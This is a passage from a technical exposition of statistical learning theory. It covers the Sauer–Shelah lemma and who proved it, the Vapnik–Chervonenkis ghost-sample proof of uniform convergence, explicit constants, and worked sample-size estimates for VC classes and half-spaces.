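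3. The number a + b counts all the labellings of the n − 1 remaining points. H shatters no d + 1 of these points, so a + b is at most G(n−1, d).
4. Consider the b labellings with two extensions as a class of their own. If this class shattered d of the remaining points, H could produce every labelling of those d points together with either label for x. It would then shatter d + 1 points, which contradicts the assumption. So the class shatters no d points, and b is at most G(n−1, d−1).
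5. H therefore produces at most G(n−1, d) + G(n−1, d−1) labellings. Pascal's identity says that C(n−1, i) + C(n−1, i−1) = C(n, i), because a choice of i items from n either omits the last item or includes it. Adding this up for i from 0 to d gives exactly G(n, d).

For example, thresholds on three readings give the labellings 000, 001, 011 and 111. Without the highest reading, these become 00, 01 and 11. Only 00 has two extensions, so a = 2, b = 1 and a + 2b = 4. For half-planes, the labellings with two extensions correspond to the regions that the new line cuts in two, so both arguments lead to the same recurrence.

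Sutherland derives the lemma from Alain Pajor's stronger result that the number of labellings H produces on a set is at most the number of subsets of that set that H shatters, counting the empty set. If H has VC dimension d, it shatters only subsets of at most d points, and there are G(n, d) of those. To prove Pajor's result, we choose a point x that some classifiers label 0 and others label 1, and split H by that label. By induction, each half shatters at least as many subsets as it produces labellings. Adding the two halves' counts of shattered subsets counts a subset T twice if both halves shatter it, but H then also shatters T together with x, which neither half can do, so the sum is still at most the number of subsets H shatters.

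### How much smaller than 2ⁿ?

A simpler bound is easier to use in later calculations. For n ≥ d ≥ 1, G(n, d) is at most (en/d)^d, where e is about 2.718:

1. Multiply each term C(n,i) of the sum by (n/d)^(d−i). This factor is at least 1, so the sum does not shrink.
2. Extend the sum from i = d to i = n, which only adds positive terms. It is now (n/d)^d times the sum of C(n,i)(d/n)^i over all i from 0 to n.
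3. By the binomial theorem, that last sum is (1 + d/n)ⁿ. Since 1 + x is at most e^x, it is at most e^d, and the product is at most (en/d)^d.

For d = 3, the numbers are:

| n | 2ⁿ | Sauer's sum G(n, 3) | (en/3)³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 20.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 176 | 744 |
| 100 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 166,751 | about 743,909 |

At n = 100, the simpler bound, (en/d)^d, is more than four times Sauer's sum. But sample sizes depend on the logarithm, and the natural logarithms of the two are 13.5 and 12.0. The natural logarithm of 2¹⁰⁰ is 69.3. The logarithm of 2ⁿ grows in proportion to n, whereas the logarithm of (en/d)^d grows only like d ln n.

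A growth function is therefore either 2ⁿ for every n or at most a polynomial in n, so none grows like 2^√n.

The lemma also bounds the VC dimension of a union of classes. Suppose a developer considers half-planes in each of 1,000 pairs of measurements. Each pair gives a class of VC dimension 3, so together they produce at most 1,000 · G(n, 3) labellings of n points. For n = 21 this is 1,562,000, which is less than the 2²¹ = 2,097,152 labellings needed to shatter 21 points, so the combined class has VC dimension at most 20. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a general version, in which the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes.

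### When the bound is exact

No bound smaller than G(n, d) can hold for every class of VC dimension d, because the class of all classifiers that label at most d points 1 reaches it. This class shatters any d points but can't label d + 1 points all 1, so its VC dimension is d. Each of its labellings of n points corresponds to a choice of at most d points to label 1, and there are exactly G(n, d) such choices.

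*Labeled compression schemes for extremal classes* (2015) calls classes that attain equality "maximum". Thresholds, intervals and the half-planes x·φ ≥ 1 are examples. *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (2020) also lists unions of up to k intervals, which have VC dimension 2k. By Pajor's result, a class that attains equality on n points must shatter every subset of at most d of them.

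A class of VC dimension d can shatter every d of the sample points and still produce fewer labellings than Sauer's sum allows. If no three of four points lie on a line, half-planes shatter every three of them but produce only 14 labellings of all four, while Sauer's sum is 15. On ten points they produce at most 92, compared with 176. The exact count therefore gives a tighter bound for linear classifiers than the general lemma does. Léon Bottou's web page *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma* credits a count of this kind to Thomas Cover's 1964 thesis, which predates the lemma.

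### Who proved the lemma?

Vapnik and Chervonenkis included a version of the lemma in their 1968 announcement and proved it in 1971. They also removed a point and wrote the two counts as a + b and a + 2b, but they obtained a weaker bound. They showed that a class of VC dimension d produces fewer than G(n, d+1) labellings of n > d points, and simplified this to at most n^(d+1) + 1. The exponent is one too large. For thresholds, the 1971 bound is quadratic in n, but the true number is n + 1. For d = 3 and n = 100, G(100, 4) is 4,087,976, about 25 times Sauer's sum.

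The 1971 lemma gives a looser bound because of how its induction starts. It requires n + 1 different labellings of n points to conclude that some point gets both labels. Two are enough, since two different labellings must differ at some point. The looser starting case carries through to every larger d. This matters little for sample sizes, because the logarithm of the bound for d = 3 and n = 100 rises only from 12.0 to 15.2. Bottou's page also describes the effect on learning theory as minimal.

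Norbert Sauer proved the optimal bound in *On the density of families of sets* (1972). He was not working on learning or statistics. In a letter that Bottou quotes, Sauer recalls that Paul Erdős mentioned the question on a visit to Calgary. He proved the bound within a few weeks. Bottou suspects the question may have originated with the 1968 announcement, which Richard Dudley had reviewed favourably in *Mathematical Reviews*, but could not confirm this.

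Saharon Shelah arrived at the same bound through model theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies structures through the statements that are true in them. Each element of a structure makes some statements in a given list true and others false. In *A Combinatorial Problem; Stability and Order for Models and Theories*, Shelah (1972) investigated how many different true-false patterns can occur. This is the same kind of count as the number of labellings, although Shelah was mainly interested in infinite sets. For finite sets, he reports only that "Perles and I" had proved the exact condition, and adds that Sauer proved it later and independently. The statement is so brief that Bottou could not find it until Dudley pointed to the page.

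Micha Perles apparently proved the lemma twice. According to *Understanding Machine Learning*, Benjy Weiss asked Perles about such a result for use in ergodic theory, and Perles, who had forgotten his first proof, proved it again. But Sauer remembers hearing from Weiss that Shelah asked both times.

The journals received Vapnik and Chervonenkis's manuscript in May 1969, Sauer's in February 1970 and Shelah's in August 1970. Recent papers divide the credit differently. *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* lists Vapnik and Chervonenkis among those who proved the lemma independently, while *On the Column Number of Delta-Modular Matrices* (2026) credits them with an earlier and "slightly weaker form".

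Mathematicians have since found quite different proofs. *VC-Dimension vs Degree* (2025) treats the labellings of n points as inputs to polynomials. It shows that a nonzero polynomial has degree at least n − d if the labellings where it is nonzero form a class of VC dimension at most d. Comparing the dimensions of two vector spaces then gives Sauer's sum. *Sauer-Shelah Lemma* (Keskin, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof of both the standard lemma and a more general version.

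## Why does that count bound the gap between held-out and population loss?

For M classifiers fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound limit the probability of a gap above ε to 2M exp(−2nε²). An infinite class H produces only Π(n) labellings of n examples, so it is tempting to pick one classifier for each labelling and put Π(n) in place of M:

P(some h in H has |L̂(h) − L(h)| > ε) ≤ 2Π(n) exp(−2nε²)  (false)

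In their *COS 511* lecture notes, Schapire and Rao (2019) give this substitution as the goal but add, "We cannot exactly do this". A correct bound of the same general form exists, with a larger count and a weaker exponent.

### Why the shortcut fails

Hoeffding's inequality requires a classifier that does not depend on the sample. Here we can pick one classifier per labelling only after seeing the sample points, so we cannot use a plain union bound, as explained in lecture notes from the University of Washington.

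The shortcut also assumes that one classifier can stand in for all the others with the same labelling. Suppose the sample is a single humidity reading of 50%. Thresholds of 51% and 99% both predict no rain for it, so they have the same held-out loss. But if all humidities are equally likely, they disagree on 48% of days, and their population losses can differ by as much as 0.48. Slides from Georgia Tech explain that the held-out loss takes finitely many values on a given sample, while the population loss can take infinitely many. Choosing the classifier with the largest gap to represent each labelling would make the choice depend even more on the sample.

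The formula fails in a small example. Let the inputs be uniform on the segment from 0 to 1, and let the correct label always be 1. H contains every classifier that predicts 1 on at most 10 points and 0 everywhere else. A fresh input has probability 0 of hitting one of those points, so every classifier in H has population loss 1. For any 10 examples we draw, H contains the classifier that predicts 1 on exactly those inputs. Its held-out loss is 0, so the largest gap is always 1. But Π(10) is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and for ε = 0.9 the formula gives 2,048 · exp(−16.2), or about 0.0002.

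This class has VC dimension 10, and uniform convergence holds for it. No classifier in H is right on more than 10 of n different inputs, so the largest gap is 10/n once n exceeds 10. The formula gives the wrong value for how large n must be before the gap becomes small.

The mistake still appears in research papers. Iosevich, Vagharshakyan and Wyman (2026), in *A Refinement of Vapnik–Chervonenkis' Theorem*, state the false formula as the classical theorem and then try to sharpen it. Their proof picks one set per labelling after the draw and concludes that

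P(some h in H has a gap above ε) ≤ Π(n) · sup P(h has a gap above ε)

where the supremum (the least upper bound) is over single classifiers h in H. In the example, any single classifier fixed in advance has a held-out loss of 1 with probability 1, which equals its population loss. The right-hand side is then 0, while the left-hand side is 1, so the step is invalid.

The paper's new bound relies on the same step, but replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a normal approximation, which adds an error term of 0.4748/√n for each labelling. In the example, the bound comes to about 154. The example does not contradict this, but the bound is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. The bound is also useless for every infinite class when n ≥ 2. Since n well-chosen points can distinguish any n + 1 different classifiers, Π(n) is at least n + 1, so the error terms add up to at least (n + 1) · 0.4748/√n,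 which is above 1.

### Replacing the population with a second sample

Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided both problems by comparing the sample with a second sample instead of with the population. This ghost sample consists of n further examples drawn independently from the same distribution. It appears only in the proof, so nobody has to collect it. The average losses of h on the original and ghost samples, L̂(h) and L̂′(h), depend only on how h labels the 2n points, so a finite count can cover both together.

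Suppose some classifier in H has a gap above ε on the first sample. Choose one such classifier, h*, by looking at the first sample only. The ghost sample played no part in the choice, so L̂′(h*) is an ordinary held-out loss for a single model. By Chebyshev's inequality, it misses L(h*) by more than ε/2 with probability at most 1/(nε²), which is at most 1/2 if n ≥ 2/ε². So at least half the time, L̂′(h*) is within ε/2 of L(h*). Since L̂(h*) is more than ε away from L(h*), the two held-out losses then differ by more than ε/2. It follows that

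P(some h in H has |L̂(h) − L(h)| > ε) ≤ 2 · P(some h in H has |L̂(h) − L̂′(h)| > ε/2)

LORIA's *Symmetrization (where we start seeing ghost samples)* proves this inequality line by line, and also proves a one-sided version for classifiers whose held-out loss is too low. At ε = 0.05, the condition n ≥ 2/ε² requires at least 800 examples. For smaller samples the final bound is above 1, so it holds trivially and we can drop the condition at the end.

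According to the Georgia Tech slides, ε has to be halved because the number of errors in a sample has a binomial distribution, which is not symmetric in general. If L̂′(h*) were equally likely to fall on either side of L(h*), then half the time it would fall on the side away from L̂(h*), and the two held-out losses would differ by more than the full ε.

### Swapping examples at random

We still have to bound the probability that two samples from the same distribution give some classifier very different losses. We pair the i-th example with the i-th ghost example, then flip a fair coin for each pair and swap its two examples if the coin lands tails. All 2n examples are independent draws from one distribution, so the swaps do not change this probability.

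Now fix the 2n examples, so that only the coins are random.

1. H produces at most Π(2n) labellings of the 2n points. However the coins land, two classifiers with the same labelling have the same L̂ and the same L̂′, so we need to keep only one classifier for each labelling.
2. Take one of these classifiers, h. For each pair, subtract its loss on the ghost example from its loss on the other example. The result is −1, 0 or 1, and a swap reverses its sign. L̂(h) − L̂′(h) is therefore an average of n independent terms with mean 0, each between −1 and 1.
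3. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to this average. The terms range over an interval of width 2, so the probability that the average is more than ε/2 away from 0 is at most 2 exp(−2n(ε/2)²/2²), which equals 2 exp(−nε²/8).
4. By the union bound, the probability that this happens for at least one of the classifiers we kept is at most 2Π(2n) exp(−nε²/8).

This holds for every possible set of 2n examples, so it also holds on average over them. With the factor of 2 from the ghost sample, the result is

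P(some h in H has |L̂(h) − L(h)| > ε) ≤ 4Π(2n) exp(−nε²/8)

which is the theorem Vapnik and Chervonenkis published in 1971.

The list of classifiers in this proof depends on the 2n examples but not on the coins, so we can apply Hoeffding's inequality with only the coins random. Each classifier on the list also represents its group exactly, because the population loss no longer appears.

The class that refuted the shortcut shows why the count has to include the ghost points. With 10 pairs, there are 1,024 ways to choose one example from each pair, and for each choice H contains a classifier that predicts 1 on exactly the chosen examples. Each of these classifiers has a loss of 0 on one sample and 1 on the other for only 2 of the 1,024 possible results of the coin flips, but for every result, some of the classifiers have these losses. The union bound is the sum of 1,024 probabilities of 2/1,024,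 which is 2, consistent with the true probability of 1. For the whole class, Π(20) is 616,666 and the theorem gives a bound of about 896,000, which is correct but useless for a sample this small.

### The constants

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the deviation term. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every h in H is at most

√(8 ln(4Π(2n)/δ) / n)

If a class has VC dimension d and 2n ≥ d, Sauer's lemma bounds ln Π(2n) by d ln(2en/d), so the deviation term tends to 0 as n grows.

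The exponent is 16 times smaller than the one for a finite class. Halving ε reduces it by a factor of 4, and doubling the width of the interval in Hoeffding's inequality reduces it by another factor of 4. The smaller exponent makes the deviation term roughly four times as large. Replacing Π(n) with Π(2n) has a much smaller effect. For thresholds and n = 10,000, it raises the logarithm of the count only from 9.2 to 9.9.

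The original proof puts all 2n points in a random order instead of swapping pairs. For a fixed labelling, it then needs a bound on the probability that a random half of the points contains far more or far fewer of the errors than the other half. Vapnik and Chervonenkis give the bound 2 exp(−nε²/8) but omit the derivation, which they call "a simple but long computation".

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a short derivation with a version of Hoeffding's inequality for sampling without replacement. If the losses on the two halves differ by ε/2, each is ε/4 away from the average over all 2n examples. The loss on a random half is that far above the average with probability at most exp(−2n(ε/4)²), which is exp(−nε²/8). Counting both directions doubles this, which gives the same constants as swapping pairs. Newer texts such as *From Approximation to Emergence*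 (2026) swap pairs, which makes the terms independent, so the ordinary Hoeffding inequality applies.

Better constants are available. Portier (2026), in *A uniform relative deviation inequality for VC-subgraph classes*, proves for countable classes that

P(some h in H has L(h) − L̂(h) > t√(L(h)/n)) ≤ (3/2) Π(2n) exp(−t²/4)

The previous best result, from 1993, had a constant of 4 instead of 3/2. Portier also proves the opposite direction, with L̂(h) under the square root and a constant of 1. Losses are at most 1, so we can replace both square roots with 1/√n and add the two bounds. The probability of any gap above ε is then at most (5/2) Π(2n) exp(−nε²/4), with an exponent twice as large as in the 1971 bound.

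It is even possible to count labellings on n points instead of 2n, as van Erven (2026), in *Machine Learning Theory 2026*, does by bounding an average before bounding a probability:

1. Let Z be the largest value of L(h) − L̂(h) over H. Replacing one example changes Z by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions of this kind, shows that Z exceeds its mean by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ.
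2. Bound the mean of Z with a ghost sample and random swaps. The largest difference between the two samples is at most the sum of two maxima, each of which involves only one sample with random signs attached to its losses.
3. Each maximum is now over at most Π(n) patterns of losses on n points. Its mean, the Rademacher complexity, is at most √(2 ln Π(n)/n), so the mean of Z is at most twice that.

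This does not justify the shortcut, because the constants differ. In the ten-point example, the bound on the mean is 2.35, well above the true value of 1.

The following figures are for thresholds, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Method | Bound on the gap, in either direction |
|---|---|
| The false formula | 0.025 |
| 1971 theorem | 0.107 |
| Counting on n points, as in van Erven | 0.099 |
| Combining both inequalities of Portier | 0.074 |

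### When the held-out loss is zero

The ghost sample gives a much stronger result for a classifier that makes no mistakes on the first sample. Schapire and Rao want to bound the probability that some such classifier has a population loss above ε. If one does and n is at least 8/ε, it makes at least nε/2 mistakes on the ghost sample with probability at least 1/2.

Fix the 2n examples and a labelling, and consider the coins again. If the classifier is wrong on both examples in some pair, one of those mistakes always ends up in the first sample. Otherwise the mistakes are in different pairs, and every one of those coins has to send its mistake to the ghost sample. With at least nε/2 mistakes, the probability of this is at most 2^(−nε/2). The union bound and the factor of 2 from the ghost sample then give

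P(some h in H has L̂(h) = 0 and L(h) > ε) ≤ 2Π(2n) · 2^(−nε/2)

The exponent now contains ε instead of ε², so halving ε only about doubles the number of examples needed. If a threshold makes no mistakes on 10,000 examples, its population loss is at most 0.0039 with 95% confidence, compared with 0.107 from the general theorem. Portier proves a version without the factor of 2 and with twice the exponent, which lowers the bound to 0.0019.

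### A condition that depends on the distribution

A particular distribution may practically never produce a set of 2n points on which H reaches Π(2n) labellings. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore also considered N, the number of labellings that H produces on the n points actually drawn, which varies from sample to sample. They proved that the largest gap over H tends to 0 in probability if and only if

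E[log₂ N] / n → 0

The ratio always has a limit between 0 and 1. If the VC dimension is finite, the limit is 0 for every distribution, by Sauer's lemma. Otherwise, the limit depends on the distribution of the points.

They show that the condition is sufficient by reusing the ghost-sample proof with the actual number of labellings of the 2n points. If the ratio tends to 0, this number is at most 2^(nε²/8) with probability tending to 1. The union bound is then at most 2(2/e)^(nε²/8), which tends to 0 because 2 is less than e.

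Uniform convergence requires the limit to be zero. If the limit is positive, H shatters some fixed fraction of the sample points with probability tending to 1 as n grows. H can then fit any labels on those points, much like the memorising classifiers, and for some ε > 0 the probability of a gap above ε tends to 1 as n grows.

Suppose each classifier predicts 1 inside some convex region of the plane and 0 outside. If the points lie on a circle, the polygon with corners at the points labelled 1 excludes all the others. The class therefore shatters any number of points on a circle, and its VC dimension is infinite. If the inputs are drawn uniformly from a circle, log₂ N equals n for every sample, and uniform convergence fails.

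If the inputs are instead uniform in a square, uniform convergence holds. We can divide the square into a grid of k by k cells. The boundary of a convex region passes through fewer than 8k of the k² cells, and every other cell is entirely inside or entirely outside the region. There are at most 3^(k²) ways to mark each cell as inside, outside or on the boundary, however large the sample is. Once the cells are marked, only points in boundary cells can still have either label, and for large n these make up at most about 8/k of the sample. So log₂ N is at most about 8n/k plus a constant that depends on k. Dividing by n leaves about 8/k for large n, which we can make as small as we like by choosing a finer grid.

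A developer who does not know the distribution cannot calculate E[log₂ N]. The 1971 theorem with Π(2n) gives a looser bound, but it does not require knowing the distribution.

### Measurability and machine-checked proofs

Vapnik and Chervonenkis assume that the largest gap is measurable, so that the event "some h in H has a gap above ε" has a probability. This assumption always holds for a countable class of measurable classifiers, and so for any class whose parameters a computer stores in a fixed number of bits, but it can fail for an uncountable class.

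Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues (2026) show in *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* how badly the bound can fail without such an assumption. They construct a probability distribution and a family of subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, each containing all the earlier ones. Each set has probability 0, but every measurable set that contains their union has probability 1. Because the sets are nested, the class has VC dimension 1, like the class of thresholds.

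Suppose the correct label is always 1 and every sampled input lies in the union. Some set in the family then contains the whole sample, and the classifier that predicts 1 exactly on that set has held-out loss 0 and population loss 1. At every sample size, any event that contains all such samples has probability 1. This construction uses only the standard axioms of set theory, whereas earlier ones needed extra assumptions such as the continuum hypothesis.

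Such classes do not arise in ordinary machine learning. Gupta (2026) shows in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* that the one-sided ghost-sample proof works whenever the correct labels are measurable and a classifier's prediction is a measurable function of its parameters and the input together. Thresholds, half-planes and standard neural networks meet the condition on predictions.

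Gupta also formalised the main results in Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a proof. The accompanying library, *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, contains 354 theorems, produced by an AI-driven proof search under human guidance, with no unproved steps. Its file *Symmetrization and Ghost Sample Infrastructure* follows the 1971 approach of reordering all 2n points. A separate Lean library, *FormalSLT*, also includes uniform bounds based on VC dimension for 0-1 loss.

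Lean checks the formal code in *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* but not the written outline. For classifiers with zero held-out loss, the outline takes the same shortcut, a union bound over the Π(n) labellings of the sample itself. The ten-point example also refutes this version if we add the classifier that always predicts 1, so that H contains a perfect classifier. With n = 10 and ε = 0.9, the union bound gives 1,024 · exp(−9), or about 0.13, but the true probability is still 1.

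## How many examples does the bound require, and how much of that is really needed?

The deviation term from the 1971 theorem is √(8(ln Π(2n) + ln(4/δ)) / n), and for a class of VC dimension d, Sauer's lemma lets us replace ln Π(2n) with d ln(2en/d). The deviation term is then at most ε as soon as

n ≥ (8/ε²) · (d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ))

Vapnik and Chervonenkis raised this question of sample size themselves, because many applications depend on it. The formula does not give n directly, since n also appears inside the logarithm on the right. But a logarithm changes slowly, so we can put in a guess, calculate the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess. For d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05:

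1. A guess of 100,000 gives about 362,900, so 100,000 is far too few.
2. Putting in 362,900 gives about 404,200.
3. Putting in 404,200 gives about 407,600, and further rounds settle just above 407,900.

So the theorem requires about 408,000 examples. To get a formula without n on the right, we can use the inequality ln x ≤ ax − ln a − 1, which holds for every a > 0. With a suitable choice of a, it shows that (16/ε²)(d ln(32/ε²) + ln(4/δ)) examples are always enough. Here that is about 633,000, or 55% more.

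The required number of examples depends most strongly on the accuracy ε. Halving ε raises it from 408,000 to 1.82 million, while doubling d raises it from 408,000 to about 801,000, and cutting δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises it only to about 445,000. With fewer than 481 examples, the deviation term is above 1, so the bound is vacuous.

For a single decision threshold tuned on 10,000 held-out examples, the theorem bounds the gap by 0.107, as calculated earlier from the exact growth function. If the threshold is instead fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 0.0136, about an eighth as large.

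### Where the 408,000 comes from

The bound requires 408,000 examples, which is 3,200 × 127.5. The first factor is 8/ε². For one model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality has 1/(2ε²) = 200 instead, so the ghost-sample proof multiplies the requirement by 16. The second factor is 10 × 12.3 + 4.4, where 12.3 is the logarithm ln(2en/d). Removing the factor of 16 and the logarithm leaves 200 × (10 + 4.4), or about 2,900. No theorem guarantees that 2,900 examples are enough, but the comparison shows how much of the 408,000 comes from those two terms.

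Combining Portier's two inequalities, which have better constants, reduces the requirement from 408,000 examples to about 191,000. Counting classifiers is a cruder method but reduces it further. If ten 64-bit numbers specify each classifier, H contains at most 2⁶⁴⁰ classifiers, and the finite-class formula requires 89,461 examples. This number is lower because the formula's proof needs no ghost sample. The 1971 theorem gives a lower number than the finite-class formula when the VC dimension is far below the number of stored bits. For example, the rule that compares x with the sum of a thousand parameters stores 64,000 bits but has VC dimension 1. Counting bits leads to a requirement of 8.9 million examples, while the theorem requires about 50,900.

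The logarithm comes from the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of all the labellings as if they never overlapped. Neighbouring thresholds differ on a single example, so they nearly always fail together. We can see how much this matters when the labels are coin flips. Every threshold then has population loss 1/2, and moving the threshold past one reading adds or removes one error with equal probability. The number of errors is therefore a random walk. A reflection argument shows that, for large n, the probability of a gap above x · 0.5/√n at some threshold is at most about

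P(|Z| > x) + 4xφ(x)

where Z is a standard normal variable and φ is its density. This equals 0.05 at x = 3.04. With 10,000 examples, the gap at the worst threshold is therefore below about 0.015 in 95% of samples, compared with the theorem's 0.107. For one fixed threshold, the corresponding figure is 0.0098. In this case, tuning the threshold really costs about 2.4 times as many examples, but the theorem charges about 62 times as many as Hoeffding's inequality does for a fixed threshold.

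The third source of slack is that the bound must hold for every distribution, while real data may allow far fewer labellings than the growth function counts. If a weather station records humidity in whole percentages from 0 to 100, thresholds can produce only 102 different classifiers on its data. The finite-class formula then permits a gap of 0.020 at n = 10,000. The theorem also allows for classifiers with a loss near 1/2, whose held-out losses vary most from sample to sample.

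### Removing the logarithm

Chaining, a method of Richard Dudley's, takes advantage of the overlap between similar classifiers. It approximates each labelling in stages and applies a separate union bound at each stage:

1. For a fraction r, choose representatives such that every labelling agrees with one of them on all but a fraction r of the sample. David Haussler proved in 1995 that (C/r)^d representatives are enough, where C is a constant. This number does not depend on n.
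2. Do this for r = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, until r is below 1/n and the representative is the labelling itself. Each labelling is now a rough approximation plus a chain of ever smaller corrections.
3. The correction at r = 1/2^j changes the labels of at most 3/2^j of the examples, so its effect on the gap has a standard deviation of order √(1/(2^j n)). The logarithm of the number of possible corrections is of order dj. By the union bound, the largest effect at this stage is of order √(d/n) · √(j/2^j).
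4. Add up the stages. The sum of √(j/2^j) over all j is about 4.1, so the total is of order √(d/n) however large n is.

A single union bound over all the labellings combines the largest standard deviation with the largest count. Chaining avoids this because the stages with many possible corrections are the ones where each correction has little effect. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy note in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) that an older covering bound by Dudley also works, with a different constant.

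These steps bound the average of the largest gap. Michel Talagrand's inequality of 1994 shows that a bound with failure probability δ adds only a term of order √(ln(1/δ)/n). As Alon and colleagues explain, the three results together give the sharp worst-case sample size for uniform convergence, which is of order

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

Talagrand left the constant unspecified. *Fully explicit large deviation inequalities for empirical processes* (Aistleitner, 2015) proves a version in which every constant is explicit. For d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, it requires about 9.5 million examples, over twenty times as many as the 1971 theorem. Its leading term is about 2,030d/ε², compared with 8d ln(2en/d)/ε² in the older bound. The newer bound becomes smaller only when the logarithm exceeds 250, which happens when n/d is around 10^109. Aistleitner's inequality still greatly reduced the earlier explicit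 constant, which was 2²⁶, or about 67 million.

The logarithm matters for the theory, but it isn't why the 1971 theorem's numbers are large. It is between about 5 and 15 at realistic sample sizes, and the known proofs that remove it have constants in the thousands.

### Why d/ε² is unavoidable in the worst case

Suppose H shatters ten points, each input is equally likely to be any of the ten, and every label is a fair coin flip. Every classifier then has population loss 1/2. With n held-out examples, each point appears about n/10 times, usually with one label slightly more common than the other. Because H shatters the points, it contains a classifier that predicts the more common label at each of them. On average, this classifier's held-out loss is about 0.4/√(n/10) below 1/2.

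For general d, the average gap is 0.4√(d/n). Keeping it below ε requires about 0.16d/ε² examples, so no proof can remove the d/ε² term. The ln(1/δ)/ε² term is necessary even for a single classifier with population loss 1/2, because its held-out loss is an average of n fair coin flips.

For d = 10, we can compare the 95th percentile of the gap in this example with the bounds:

| Examples n | 1971 theorem | Portier, both inequalities | Coin flips on ten points |
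|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.056 |
| 10,000 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.018 |
| 100,000 | 0.095 | 0.067 | 0.0056 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.0018 |

Reaching ε = 0.05 takes about 1,300 examples in the coin-flip case. The number sufficient for every class of VC dimension 10 and every distribution is therefore between 1,300 and Portier's 191,000.

The labels in this example are pure noise, but learning can require order d/ε² examples even without noise. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, study data in which every input has one fixed correct label, but possibly no classifier in H gets them all right. They cite a 2014 result that, for every d, some class of VC dimension d still needs this many examples. We could replace each of the ten points with a huge group of inputs whose labels someone fixed once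 by coin flips. A sample would hardly ever contain the same input twice, so its labels would look like fresh coin flips.

This requires classifiers that differ on a very large number of inputs. Ben-David and colleagues show that if no two classifiers in H differ on more than K inputs, an algorithm that memorises part of the data can learn from far fewer examples. For a fixed d, the number of examples grows like K^(1/3)/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

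### Classifiers with few errors

The coin-flip example depends on losses near 1/2. For a classifier with a population loss of 0.01, the standard deviation of the held-out loss is about a fifth as large.

First-order bounds extend this advantage to a whole class. Kontorovich and Larsen (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, derive one from the general theorem in Li, Long and Srinivasan (2001), *Improved Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Learning*. For some constant c and all n above a constant times d + ln(1/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

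|L̂(h) − L(h)| ≤ c · [ √(L̂(h) · (d ln(e/L̂(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / n) + (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ]

When L̂(h) is large, the square-root term dominates and the bound has the same order as the one from chaining. When L̂(h) = 0, that term is zero and the bound is of order d ln(n/d)/n, like the ghost-sample bound for classifiers with no held-out errors.

The constant c is unspecified, but Portier gives a bound of the same type with explicit constants. By this bound, with 95% confidence, the population loss of a threshold tuned on 10,000 examples exceeds its held-out loss by at most 0.049 if the held-out loss is 0.4, 0.026 if it is 0.1, and 0.010 if it is 0.01. For a class of VC dimension 10, about 2,120 examples are enough to show that every classifier with no held-out errors has a population loss of at most 0.05, which is about a ninetieth of the 191,000 required to cover all classifiers in the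 class.

### Half-spaces with and without an offset

A first-order bound that holds for all classes of VC dimension d may be loose for a particular class. The strongest lower bound known to hold for every class is of order √(L̂(h)d/n) + d/n, without the logarithms in the upper bound. Earlier work showed that the logarithms are necessary for the class of classifiers that single out at most d points, but linear classifiers can't reproduce that class in general.

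Kontorovich and Larsen show that the logarithms are also necessary for half-spaces with an offset (those whose boundary need not pass through the origin) in two or more dimensions. In the plane, we can see why by placing k equally likely inputs evenly around a circle, all with the correct label 1. A line can separate any one point from the rest. If the sample misses a point, a half-plane that labels only that point 0 makes no held-out errors but has population loss 1/k.

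It takes about k ln k draws to get every one of k points at least once, so a sample of n draws will probably miss a point even when k is only about n/ln n, which makes the loss 1/k about ln n/n. For example, 10,000 draws from 1,400 points miss at least one about two-thirds of the time. When the dimension m is even, the proof uses m/2 circles, each in its own pair of coordinates, and a single half-space can cut off one missed point from each. With probability at least 1/15, some half-space without held-out errors then has a population loss of at least m ln(n/m)/(144n). A similar construction, using points that appear unusually rarely in the sample, shows that the logarithm in the square-root term is also necessary.

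Half-planes whose boundary passes through the origin behave differently. They can't cut off one point from a circle, because each contains exactly half of it. Suppose one such half-plane is always right, and rotate its boundary. The set of inputs on which the rotated classifier is wrong only grows as the angle increases, so for each direction of rotation these sets are nested. If any of them has probability above ε and contains no sampled input, the same is true of the smallest one with probability at least ε. A sample misses that single set with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, and adding the two directions of rotation gives 2(1 − ε)ⁿ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every half-plane through the origin without held-out errors therefore has a population loss of at most

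ln(2/δ) / n

The formula contains no ln n, and its proof doesn't require counting labellings. It holds for thresholds too, since moving a threshold also produces nested sets. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it limits the loss to 0.00037, whereas Portier's general inequality gives 0.0019.

Kontorovich and Larsen also remove the logarithm for half-planes through the origin that make errors, except for a ln ln n term that comes from covering all levels of loss at once. The improvement does not extend to three dimensions, because a half-space through the origin can reproduce any half-plane with an offset if the third coordinate is 1 for every input.

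### Learning with fewer examples than uniform convergence

In the circle example, the half-plane that cuts off a missed point is a poor choice, but a uniform bound has to cover it even though it has no held-out errors. A learning algorithm only has to avoid choosing such classifiers. In the realizable setting, where some classifier in H is always right, no algorithm can guarantee a loss below order (d + ln(1/δ))/n. Uniform convergence gives d ln(n/d)/n in place of the d/n term, which is larger by a factor of ln(n/d).

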